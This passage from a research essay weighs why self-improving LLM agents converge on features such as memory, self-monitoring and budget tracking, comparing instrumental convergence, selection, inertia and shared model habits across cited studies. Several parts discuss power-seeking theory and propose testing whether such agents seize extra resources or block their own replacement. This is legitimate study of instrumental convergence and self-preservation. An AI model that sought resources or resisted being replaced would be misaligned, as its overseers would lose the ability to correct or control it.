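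Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, the agent is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents might still choose power more often than not. This answers Thorstad only for agents whose goals are unknown, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

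The gap between useful and adopted is probably smaller for memory than for power. Few goals conflict with keeping notes, so an agent that would refuse to rob a bank has no similar reason to refuse a notes file. The more likely obstacles are practical. The language model has to think of the feature, the edit has to work, and the benefit has to exceed the cost in the rounds that remain. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising useful means. If he is right, stronger models should add memory more often when it is worth having, and should also be more likely to leave it out when it isn't. (Selection can spread a useful feature even if no agent recognises its value.)

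### The same features under different objectives

If instrumental convergence explains the features of self-improving agents, agents with very different objectives should acquire the same meta-capabilities, because those capabilities help with almost any objective. Agents that write software, review papers or design rewards for robots should all develop ways to remember past edits and check their own results. Features that help with only one kind of task, such as a checklist for judging papers, should vary with the objective.

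Researchers could even reverse an objective, rewarding one group of agents for predicting a conference's decisions correctly and another for getting as many wrong as possible. The two groups should give opposite verdicts, but both should keep records of which edits worked. This test would be fairly weak because both groups need the same knowledge about papers. Unrelated objectives would provide stronger evidence.

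The view also predicts when these features should be missing. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them. Whatever the objective, memory should be rare in very short runs, or when an agent can't learn anything about future edits from past ones. Self-monitoring should appear wherever an agent can measure its results and act on what it finds. Budget tracking needs a known limit, so it should depend much more on the rules of the run than on the objective.

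## Shared origin, and where the four views disagree

Agents with unrelated objectives could also end up alike because a language model wrote all their code. Language models learn to program largely from software that people wrote, and people log errors, save results to files and print summaries. A model may therefore add a logging class or a memory file whenever someone asks it to improve code, whether or not it helps.

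The performance tracker in *Hyperagents* fits this explanation well. The code Zhang and colleagues print is a Python class that timestamps every score, saves the history in a standard text format, and can report the best, worst and average scores. Apart from a field for the generation number, it would look ordinary in almost any software project.

Models do have habits of this kind. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that they tend to write Python and use popular libraries, which may lead them to overlook better alternatives.

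Coding agents' logging habits are less consistent. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, mention an earlier evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had an over-logging rate of nearly 83%. They compared 4,550 code changes from coding agents with 3,276 from people, across 81 open-source projects. In 58% of the projects, agents changed logging less often than people did. Where both added logging, agents wrote 30% more log statements per 1,000 lines. When people asked for logging in their instructions, agents failed to comply 67% of the time.

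So agents do not add logs out of habit, at least when they have a specific task. A meta agent whose only instruction is to modify any part of its code is probably freer to act out of habit.

### How alike different models are

If only one model had such habits, researchers could expose them by repeating an experiment with another model. This works less well if most models share the habits. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) suggests that code from different models looks alike because the models learn from overlapping collections such as GitHub and have similar architectures, and because competitive programming problems have few valid solutions. A shortage of valid solutions would make programs similar even if the models that wrote them had nothing in common, so researchers have to separate its effect from that of shared training.

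Research on ordinary text has the same difficulty. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended questions and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the baseline for this similarity was answers to unrelated questions. They found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same question, though some remains after accounting for this.

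Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used a stricter comparison. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 questions, and measured the distance between answers in 25 ways:

similarity between models = (R − B) / (R − W)

Here R is the average distance between random pairs of answers. B is the distance between different models' answers to the same question, and W is the distance between one model's repeated answers to that question. A score of 1 means different models' answers are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 means they are no more alike than random pairs. For overall meaning, R was 0.895, B was 0.176 and W was 0.101, which gives a score of 0.91. For one measure of shared wording, the score was only 0.34.

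Qiu and colleagues also compared releases from 2024 to 2026. Each model's answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Repeating an experiment with the same model therefore probably gives less varied results than it did two years ago.

Code shows a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. C++ solutions from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for solutions from different models. Changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made a difference of only 0.02 to 0.03. The models differed more in surface details than in how their programs worked. Two memory tools could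 therefore look different and still reflect the same habit.

### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes are a better test of common origin than shared good features, because usefulness can explain why two agents share a good feature but can't easily explain a shared mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. In a second set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

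Even shared mistakes don't prove shared training, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. Nogueira and colleagues recount a classic experiment in which programs written independently by human developers also often failed on the same inputs.

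Models do seem more alike than people, though. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

It is unclear whether better models will make agents more or less alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, but in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models had more distinctive failures.

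Changing the model may also help less than the correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, it rose slightly. Their formula shows why:

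chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. The same formula works for features. If two models each add a logging class in 80% of runs, both will add one 64% of the time with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.3 raises this only to 69%. If each model added the feature in 10% of runs, the same correlation would raise the overlap from 1% to nearly 4%. A rare feature that both models add is therefore better evidence of a shared source than a frequent one. For a frequent feature, researchers first need to know how often each model adds it when it is useless.

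### Conformity without efficiency

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell examined how organisations become alike without becoming more efficient. They argued that once organisations form an established field, people who rationally try to change them make them more similar. In their view, the pressure to become alike now comes less from market competition than from the state and the professions, through coercion, imitation, and the norms that professionals share.

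Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, describes one of their examples, the New York public television station WNET. The station depended on government money and, after severe cuts, had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants recommended a more top-down structure that would make it seem modern, and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

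For agents, coercion comes from the rules of the experiment. The starting agent in *Hyperagents* scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. Every successful lineage had to fix this, so the format-handling code they share reflects what the test required and is little evidence of what agents tend to invent.

Imitation happens when a meta agent reads earlier designs. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that building on selected past designs improved performance but made the resulting agents less diverse. Part of this drop in diversity may come from the measure, which counts agents as similar when they solve the same questions, so any two good agents look alike.

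Professional training is the closest match to shared origin. Managers with the same education take the same ideas to different firms, much as a language model brings the same conventions to every agent it edits. A language model that edits thousands of agents also resembles the consulting firms DiMaggio and Powell describe, which spread a few organisational models across the country.

The comparison is limited because WNET could gain from looking modern to the people who controlled its money, whereas tidy, professional code doesn't raise an agent's score on an automated benchmark. A useless convention can therefore persist in an agent only through the model's habits or inertia. Organisations also imitate one another more when they are uncertain. If agents do too, those with noisy scores should contain more conventional features than those with clear feedback.

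### Why five runs are not five observations

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. Every run of their system on paper review and robot rewards began with the same simple agent, unchanging language model and one-line instruction. If memory appeared in all five runs, that would be good evidence that this model and starting program reliably produce memory, but much weaker evidence about self-improving agents in general.

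*How predictable is adaptation from standing genetic variation?* explains that some biologists make a similar distinction. They call it parallel evolution when populations with nearly identical founders change in the same direction, and convergent evolution when the founders had already diverged. In one experiment, fruit flies from three different regions reached the same state in a range of traits as they adapted to laboratory life. Five runs from one starting agent are closer to parallel evolution. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites a finding that, in nature, species repeat the same genetic solution less often the longer ago they separated.

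Researchers who use panels of language models as judges have a formula for how much independent evidence a panel provides. *SynthAVE* (2026) gives it as:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With an average error correlation of 0.36, 21 judges are equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Ignoring this correlation can change a study's conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a test that treated every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of panels, compared with 52% for a test that did not.

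The correlation between agent runs could be quite different. But if it were also 0.36, five runs would provide about as much information as two independent ones, and any number of runs with the same setup would provide no more than 2.8 independent ones.

Results on different goals are not always separate observations either. Zhang and colleagues had agents work on paper review and robot rewards within the same run, choosing parents by their average score on both. A memory tool that served both goals could therefore have been invented only once. They also started math-grading runs from agents produced in earlier runs, some of which already had memory and performance tracking. Finding those features at the end of such a run would show that agents kept them, not that they reinvented them.

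### What each view predicts

The table sets out what we should expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

| Feature | Selection and copying | Inertia | Instrumental convergence | Shared origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Spreads in long lineages, and varies between separate runs | Stays once much other code reads it, even if it stops helping | Appears under almost any objective, if past edits are a guide to later ones | Appears in most runs with the same model, even where it can't help |
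| Self-monitoring | Spreads where it has led to better-scoring descendants | Automatic checks last, but optional reviews disappear | Appears wherever an agent can measure its results and act on them | Appears as ordinary logging, often with no code that reads the logs |
| Budget tracking | Stays rare unless it comes with something more useful | Disappears easily, because little code depends on it | Appears where agents know of a limit that affects their choices | Appears where prompts mention a limit, if models usually respond with a plan |

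*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) reports that agents developing other agents rarely checked how much time they had left, and often stopped abruptly when it ran out. Budget tracking would have helped these agents, so its usefulness alone does not reliably lead agents to acquire it.

### Four questions that separate the views

Checking for convergence means seeing whether a feature recurs when both the model and the goal change. One model might write a memory file for any goal, and a feature that several models add might only suit the particular task. Researchers have begun to compare evolved harnesses across models and programming languages, but a habit common to all the models would still look like convergence. A run limited to a single edit is a useful control, because no later version will read any notes the agent leaves. If the meta agent knows this and still adds a memory as often as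 in long runs, it is probably following a habit.

Researchers can also remove a feature and see whether the agents' scores drop. They should drop if agents have the feature because it is useful. Hitchhiking and inertia can both preserve a feature that makes no difference. Shared origin is compatible with either result, since programmers keep logs for good reasons and a model may have learned a useful habit from them. A drop might explain why a feature lasted, but not why the model first wrote it.

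A better test of inertia is whether a feature outlasts its usefulness. Inertia predicts that it will if enough other code depends on it. Selection may remove a useless feature very slowly if the feature does little harm. If agents adopt features for their usefulness, capable agents should drop a feature once it does more harm than good. Shared origin predicts that agents may delete a useless feature and later write it again. To distinguish this from inertia, researchers could delete the feature, repair the code that used it, and let the run continue. If inertia alone had preserved the feature, it should stay gone. If it returns even though it can't help, the likely reason is the model's tendency to write it.

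It is still unclear whether these features predict resource seeking or self-preservation. Only instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect this, because it treats all of them as means to almost any goal. Researchers could test it by giving agents a chance to obtain extra rounds or to stop others from replacing their code, then checking whether agents that had acquired memory and self-monitoring took that chance more often than equally capable agents that had not. They would need to repeat the test with different models, since one model could have learned both kinds of behaviour from the same text.

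## Do separate runs acquire the same features?

Zhang and colleagues report how many runs acquired a feature for only one part of the Hyperagents experiment, in which agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. All five runs in that part arrived at a version of the same textbook rule. For memory, self-monitoring and budget tracking, they show example code but don't say how many runs had each feature. A later experiment provides better evidence about which features recur because it repeated one procedure across eight programming languages and three language models, although its agents had a place to store memories from the start.

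### Tasks and scores in Hyperagents

The agents in *Hyperagents* worked on four kinds of task:

- In coding, an agent changes a software project to follow a written instruction, and the result has to pass the project's tests.
- In paper review, it reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it.
- In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which then trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the run, the robot has to walk forward at a set speed. In the final test it has to raise its body as high as possible, and jumping works better than standing tall.
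- In math grading, it marks solutions to Olympiad problems, and its score is the share of marks that match those of human experts.

Coding runs lasted 80 rounds. Runs that combined paper review and robot rewards lasted 100, and each new agent in them first reviewed ten papers and wrote three reward functions. An agent that failed completely at either task skipped the full tests of both and scored zero on everything it skipped. An agent that reviewed papers well but could not write a working reward function therefore had a low chance of being selected as a parent.

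After each run, Zhang and colleagues took the best agent and gave it tasks that no agent in the run had seen. The table shows the median score over five runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. (They present these ranges as 95% confidence intervals, but with only five runs their resampling method simply returns the lowest and highest results.)

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
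|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Full Hyperagents system | 0.71 (0.59–0.75) | 0.37 (0.36–0.44) |
| Same, but the meta agent never changes | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) | 0.21 (0.18–0.35) |
| Same, but without an archive | 0.00 (0.00–0.56) | 0.12 (0.00–0.35) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 (0.00–0.51) | 0.00 (0.00–0.09) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised for these tasks | 0.59 (0.57–0.65) | 0.35 (0.31–0.39) |
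| Human-designed solution | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The researchers made the customised version by rewriting the prompt used to diagnose failures. The full Hyperagents system scored higher than this version on both tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. Hyperagents' score on the full coding benchmark rose from 0.08 to 0.27, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's had risen from 0.14 to 0.31.

Runs of the same method from the same starting point could end with very different scores. Without an archive, the median run scored 0 on paper review, while the best scored 0.56. We therefore can't assume that the features one run acquired also appeared in the others.

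### What the acquired code does

Zhang and colleagues describe these meta-capabilities:

| Feature | What the code does | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation analysis | Reads up to ten result files, calculates the success rate and collects error messages | Past results |
| Plans based on rounds left | Adds one of three pieces of advice to the meta agent's prompt | Number of rounds left |
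| Bias detection | Counts each version's verdicts and warns when one dominates | Past results |
| Performance tracking | Saves every score and, once there are ten, compares the latest five with the five before | Past results |
| Improvement log | Lists earlier versions' results, the likely causes of failure and the fixes tried | Past results and the agent's own code |
| Prompt templates | Builds prompts from reusable parts, such as step-by-step instructions or worked examples | None |
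| Memory | Stores dated notes in a file and retrieves them by name | None |

The improvement log is the most elaborate form of self-monitoring. In one entry, the agent noted that version 66 had accepted 94% of papers and rejected only 8% of those it should have rejected. The agent attributed this to gentle wording in the reviewing prompt, such as "critical yet fair", and replaced that wording with specific grounds for rejection.

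Some of these features contain mistakes. One of the agent's summaries lists a 53% acceptance rate for version 64, while another lists a 53% rejection rate. The version's accuracy on accepted and rejected papers suggests that the first is right. The code for evaluation analysis is meant to read recent results, but it takes the last ten files in whatever order the computer lists them, so it could be reading old ones. Selection would remove such errors only if they lowered the scores of the agent's descendants.

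Prompt templates are the least convincing meta-capability on the list. They make later edits easier, because a version can change one template instead of several prompts. But avoiding repeated code is standard programming advice, and a language model might follow it in any project.

Features for solving tasks differed more from one task to another than features for improving the agent did. Paper reviewers acquired checklists of common weaknesses, reward designers acquired a list of the variables in the robot simulator, and math graders acquired decision trees for awarding marks. Instrumental convergence predicts this difference, but so does any theory in which agents respond to their test results.

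### How many runs had each feature

A printed example shows that a feature arose at least once. If memory arose in only 20% of runs, there would still be a 67% chance of finding it in at least one of five runs, and a researcher looking for interesting code would probably print it. Two of the examples, the memory notes and the improvement log, probably come from the same run, because both cover versions 55, 64 and 66 with matching accuracy figures.

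Zhang and colleagues come closest to counting the runs that acquired each feature when they describe a later test, which used one agent from each of the five runs on papers and robots. They write that these agents had features such as performance tracking and memory, but they do not say that all five had both.

They have also published the logs, so somebody else could do the counting. Even finding a feature in all five runs would leave some doubt about how reliably it arises, because a feature that arises in 55% of runs will appear in all five about 5% of the time.

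### The rule that appeared in every run

Textbooks call the recurring rule for choosing parents the upper confidence bound, and usually explain it with slot machines. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best average so far may never discover a better one. The gambler can avoid this by adding a bonus to each machine's average, which is larger for machines with fewer plays, and then playing the machine with the highest total. In the agents' version, machines become possible parents and plays become children:

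priority = score + w × √(ln(all children + 1) / (this agent's children + 1))

The score is the agent's rescaled benchmark score, and w sets how much exploration counts. Suppose w is 0.5 and the archive's agents have had 50 children in total. Agent A scores 1.0 and has nine children, so its priority is 1.0 + 0.31 = 1.31. Agent B scores 0.6 but has no children, so its priority is 0.6 + 0.99 = 1.59, and B becomes the next parent. Once B has one child, its priority falls to 1.30 and A is narrowly ahead again.

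Agents wrote versions of this rule and also lotteries that favoured high scorers to an adjustable degree. In several runs, agents added a check for stagnation, one of which raised w by 40% whenever scores had become nearly identical.

The upper confidence bound appeared in all five runs, which is good evidence that the same language model reliably produces the same rule for the same problem. It is less clear why. The rule addresses a real difficulty, and the researchers' lottery also favours agents with few children, but the model may simply have reproduced the rule from its training data.

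One detail makes the rule look borrowed. On a slot machine, every play updates the average, so a machine that keeps losing becomes less attractive. In the printed formula, an agent's score stays the same however badly its children do. What matters when choosing a parent is how good the next child will be, so a rule designed for this purpose would probably take the existing children's scores into account. However, the researchers' lottery leaves them out too, so people also overlook this or decide that it isn't worth the trouble. (The rewritten rules did not outperform that lottery.)

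### What the starting program supplied

The one-line prompt in *Hyperagents* mentions only the location of the agent's code. A language model reading the starting program would find two unused inputs, the past results and the number of rounds left. Programmers who notice an unused input usually use it or delete it, so it isn't very surprising that agents wrote code to summarise the results and plan around the remaining rounds.

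A researcher could test this explanation by adding an irrelevant input, such as the computer's name, and checking whether agents also build a feature that uses it. The researcher could also leave out the number of rounds and see whether agents start counting rounds on their own.

Memory and prompt templates required only the ability to write files, so unused inputs can't explain them, but the language model might. Outside coding, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote every edit in every run, and its training data probably included a good deal about how people design agents. Memory is a standard part of an agent in the survey by Ren and colleagues, so the model may add it because agents normally have it.

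Other models did some of the tasks. GPT-4o reviewed the papers, for example, and Claude wrote the bias detector in response to its lopsided verdicts. The need for a feature can therefore come from one model and the habit of writing it from another, so researchers could vary them separately. If they replaced GPT-4o with a reviewer that gave balanced verdicts, bias detectors should become rarer if Claude writes them because they are useful, but stay as common if it writes them out of habit.

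The published logs allow a rougher comparison. In the coding runs, an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the edits, and the agents had a different objective. If those agents also built memories and performance trackers, that would be evidence that the features aren't specific to one model or one task. But both models come from the same company, so they may tend to make similar edits.

### Features found by earlier systems

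Earlier self-improving programs acquired different features, mostly ones suited to what they were meant to improve. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an improver, a program that takes a solution to a problem, prompts a language model for better ones and returns the best. The improver then receives its own code as the solution to improve. Each new version gets a score for how well it improves solutions to other problems.

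The language model rewrote the improver to use methods such as beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. As with the upper confidence bound, a model that had to improve a search procedure used well-known ways of searching through many possible solutions. Substantial improvements became less frequent when the researchers replaced the code for scoring solutions with a description in English. The code a model can read evidently affects what it writes, which makes the unused inputs in *Hyperagents* more of a concern.

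Zhang and colleagues started the Darwin Gödel Machine with an agent that could only view and replace whole files. Its descendants acquired tools for viewing selected lines and replacing specific text. They also began making several attempts at a task, using earlier attempts in later ones, and having a language model pick the best. Using earlier attempts is a kind of memory, but it isn't a meta-capability because it helps with the task at hand.

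The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) also edits its own code, and its developers judged it on cost and speed as well as its benchmark score. It too acquired better file-editing tools, along with tools for finding where a program defines something.

So two separate systems both acquired better editing tools. This is probably because both worked on programming tasks and began with basic tools, so a clumsy editor limited everything else they did. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also had a strong hint, because the researchers' prompt asked for general improvements and gave "better or new tools" as an example.

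### One procedure in eight programming languages

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) compares what agents acquire when the task and the language model change but the improvement procedure does not. The study paired eight programming languages with three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), making 24 combinations. Each began with the same minimal harness: a short prompt, one tool for running commands, an empty memory and an empty file for hooks, which are pieces of code that can give the agent advice while it works.

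In each round, an agent tried to fix bugs in 20 software tasks. The language model diagnosed the failures, edited the harness and predicted which tasks the new version would solve. The next round tested those predictions, and the system could reverse harmful edits. After three rounds, Yang and colleagues tested the best harness on unseen tasks. The 24 runs shared no archive, so features could not pass between them.

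The table shows the change in the percentage of new tasks solved, in percentage points:

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | +80.0 | +30.0 | +5.7 |
| C++ | +74.3 | +31.4 | +4.3 |
| Rust | +61.1 | +16.7 | −3.7 |
| TypeScript | +51.9 | +19.3 | −2.0 |
| C | +51.7 | +26.7 | +8.3 |
| JavaScript | +44.4 | +20.4 | −1.8 |
| Go | +24.1 | +14.8 | 0.0 |
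| Python | −1.8 | −7.1 | 0.0 |

None of the changes for GPT-5-mini was large enough to rule out chance, and no model improved on Python. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap between the other 14 harnesses by dividing the number of items two harnesses share by the number that appear in either. For general rules, such as keeping changes small, the average overlap between languages was 0.55 for Claude and 0.57 for DeepSeek. For concrete details, such as the command that runs the tests, it was 0.12 and 0.14. If two harnesses had nine items each, an overlap of 0.55 would mean they shared six or seven, and 0.12 would mean they shared about two.

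Claude's harnesses for C++ and Go both contain rules against editing test files and making unnecessary changes, along with instructions to start from the failing test and check that the code compiles. But they refer to different commands and different test files. The C++ harness also has a rule about updating saved copies of expected output, while the Go harness has one about including newly created files in the submission.

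The low overlap in details is partly inevitable, since a command for compiling C++ is no use in Go. The overlap in general rules is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues ran each combination only once. If two runs on the same language also overlapped by about 0.55, harnesses for different languages would differ no more than harnesses from repeated runs. They also compared languages only within each model, so they did not measure how much Claude's harness for a language resembled DeepSeek's.

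### Why the same rules kept appearing

The rule against editing tests recurred because editing them can make even a correct fix score zero. After an agent submits its fix, the grader adds its own tests to the project. If the agent has changed the same test files, the two sets of changes conflict and the tests can't run. These conflicts caused 16 of Claude's 18 failures in the first round on C++. After Claude added the rule, its success rate on the practice tasks rose from 10% to 62.5%.

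This is fairly good evidence that agents adopt some features because they are useful. Programmers usually regard adding a test as good practice, and Claude did it without being asked, so a rule against it is more likely to be a response to the failures than a product of the model's own habits. But the rule is useful only under this benchmark's rules, like the answer-formatting code in *Hyperagents*, so we should not expect it wherever agents fix bugs.

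Rules also tended to be missing where agents did not need them. GPT-5-mini seldom edited test files when it shouldn't, and its memory had no rule against it, even for languages where the other two models put this rule first. DeepSeek's JavaScript harness had no rule about checking that code compiles, because JavaScript doesn't need compiling. When Yang and colleagues moved this harness to TypeScript, it did worse than the minimal harness. TypeScript's testing tools often skip the type check that the grader runs, so agents submitted code that passed their own tests and then failed grading.

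Yang and colleagues condensed the memories from all the languages into ten guidelines that name no commands or files, to see how much of the benefit came from general rules. With DeepSeek, these guidelines gave the whole benefit of a specialised harness in Go and JavaScript, but only 68% in Java, 65% in C++ and 48% in TypeScript. The rules that recur most widely are therefore useful on their own, though some languages also need details that agents have to learn separately.

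Claude's Go harness contains advice to search for the relevant lines instead of reading whole files. This is close to resource tracking but not quite the same, because the advice is the same at every stage of a task. Claude's C++ harness has no such advice. Agents working on Go reached their step and cost limits more often than those working on C++, so the difference is what we would expect if agents acquire resource-saving features when a limit affects them. However, the researchers' procedure also recommended this sort of remedy for agents that ran out of budget.

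### Usefulness or habit

In most of these runs, the same model solved the tasks and edited the harness. Changing the model therefore changed both the mistakes that needed fixing and the model's editing tendencies, so we can't tell which affected the result.

In one case, Yang and colleagues separated the effect of a shared need from that of one model's habits. DeepSeek always attempted the Go tasks, but the model editing its harness was either Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek itself or GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from OpenAI. All three editors found ways to stop DeepSeek from changing test files, and its success rate rose from 18.5% to between 33% and 36% with each editor. Models from three companies responded to the same need in the same way, which is difficult to explain as one model's habit.

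The procedure gave them a lot of help, though. It automatically identified failures caused by edited tests and suggested limiting what the agent could change. Three programmers given the same diagnosis and advice would probably write similar rules too. The case also covers only one language, so it is a promising but very small test.

In another experiment, which points towards habit, Yang and colleagues blocked the command that runs the failing test and made the error message state the remedy. The grader applied the same block, so general good practice could not help, and the agent had to learn that particular remedy. The language model wrote the same general advice about checking one's work that it had written elsewhere, and did not record the remedy. Success on new tasks went from 76.1% to 71.7%, a change small enough to be noise. Shared origin predicts that models will write familiar features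 even where they can't help, and this is a fairly clear example.

Agents in these runs almost never wrote new tools, although the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did so repeatedly. Their starting points and prompts differed, so the contrast may not reflect a difference in the models' tendencies. It does suggest that how researchers set up the search strongly affects which kinds of features recur.

Both explanations therefore seem right about some features. The rule against editing tests looks like a response to a need, and the general advice about checking one's work looks at least partly like a habit. The upper confidence bound could be either. Memory is the hardest to classify, because Zhang and colleagues did not count the runs that invented it, and Yang and colleagues supplied an empty memory with a limit of 12 entries. The lessons found in that memory show that models will use a memory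 they are given, but not that they would have created one.

A better test of memory would start from a harness with nowhere to store notes, use the same model to solve the tasks throughout, and try several editing models. It would also run each combination several times to show how much results vary by chance. This need not be expensive, since Yang and colleagues spent about $1,400 on their main set of 24 combinations, and five runs of each would cost roughly $7,000.

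## Do the acquired features cause the improvement, and do they work on new tasks?

A feature can appear in every run without helping any agent. To test whether the features in their Hyperagents runs were useful, Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and had them grade mathematics, a task outside both fields.

### Improvement@k

They measured the results with improvement@k. A meta agent receives a starting task agent and has k rounds to produce better versions of it:

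improvement@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

The meta agent stays the same for all k rounds. If it could rewrite itself, the result would mix its initial skill with any skill it gained during those rounds.

Suppose the starting task agent scores 0.20 on the test, and the meta agent produces three versions:

| Version | Score on validation tasks | Score on test tasks |
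|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Validation tasks are a separate set used only for choosing the best version. Version 2 did best on them, so improvement@3 is 0.46 − 0.20 = 0.26. Zhang and colleagues' published formula uses the highest test score instead, which would give 0.33, but they chose by validation score for their results. This is fairer, because a version can get the highest test score partly by luck.

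### From papers and robots to mathematics

Zhang and colleagues transferred one agent from each of five earlier runs. They chose the agent whose descendants had improved on it most on average, after multiplying each descendant's gain by 0.6 for every edit between the two. For example, an agent that scored 0.40 and had children at 0.50 and 0.40 and a grandchild at 0.60 would get (0.10 × 0.6 + 0 + 0.20 × 0.36) / 3 = 0.044. The results are therefore for the most promising agent in each run, and a typical agent would probably have done worse.

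Each transferred agent then had 50 rounds to build a grader for Olympiad solutions. To find out which half of the agent mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with only the evolved task agent, only the evolved meta agent, and neither:

| Transferred part | Median improvement@50 | The five runs, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Only the task agent | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
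| Only the meta agent | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

The evolved meta agent accounts for nearly all of the gain. Its worst run reached 0.55, while the original meta agent never got above 0.13 when it started from the original task agent. An evolved task agent helped a lot in one run and little or not at all in the others. These results are strong evidence that the agents had become better at modifying agents, and that this skill extends to tasks that don't involve papers or robots.

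The transfer result is much weaker evidence about memory or performance tracking. Zhang and colleagues credit these features because they found them in the transferred agents' code, but they moved each meta agent as a whole, so one feature might have caused all of the improvement while the others did nothing.

Two details of the test make it even harder to credit memory with the improvement. Zhang and colleagues separated the meta agent from the task agent by removing every edit to one or the other, but they don't explain how they treated tools kept in their own files, as the memory might be. They also reset the meta agent to its starting version in every round. If the reset also erased its new notes, the memory could have contributed only old notes about papers and robots.

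### A starting score of zero

All the task agents in this test began with a score of about zero. The original task agent's answers were in the wrong format, as in paper review, so its score was not evidence that the language model couldn't grade mathematics.

Fixing the answer format may explain much of the gain. ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, scores 0.67 on the same test tasks with a single carefully written prompt. A model with sensible instructions and the right answer format can evidently do about as well as the transferred agents. Their main advantage may have been noticing the format problem, and code that collects error messages from past results would help with that. In that case, evaluation analysis would have contributed more to the gain than memory.

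When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the original agent reached a median of 0.610 and the transferred agents reached 0.640, a difference that was not statistically significant. The acquired features gave agents a head start, but there is no clear evidence that they improved the final result.

Zhang and colleagues also started a run with ProofAutoGrader, a grader that already worked, and a transferred meta agent. After 200 rounds, the test score had risen from 0.67 to 0.70. Accuracy on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used during the run, rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions and slightly worse at recognising fully correct ones. These gains are far smaller than 0.63 but are probably a better guide to what the features add once an agent's output is readable.

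### A recurring rule against a designed one

The rule for choosing parents that agents wrote in all five runs of a side experiment is the best-documented case of a recurring feature. If features recur because they are the best available, this rule should have done very well. These are the average scores on paper review and robot rewards, starting from 0.030:

| Rule for choosing parents | Median of five runs | Lowest and highest run |
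|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| The researchers' lottery | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but five runs are too few to rule out real differences. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares runs in pairs. With five pairs, it can give a p-value below 0.05 only if the test is one-sided and one method wins all five. The agents' rules may well be better than random choice and worse than the lottery, as the medians suggest.

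Selection also had little to do with the rule becoming common, because in each round the newest agent in the archive decided how to choose parents, even if it had scored badly.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

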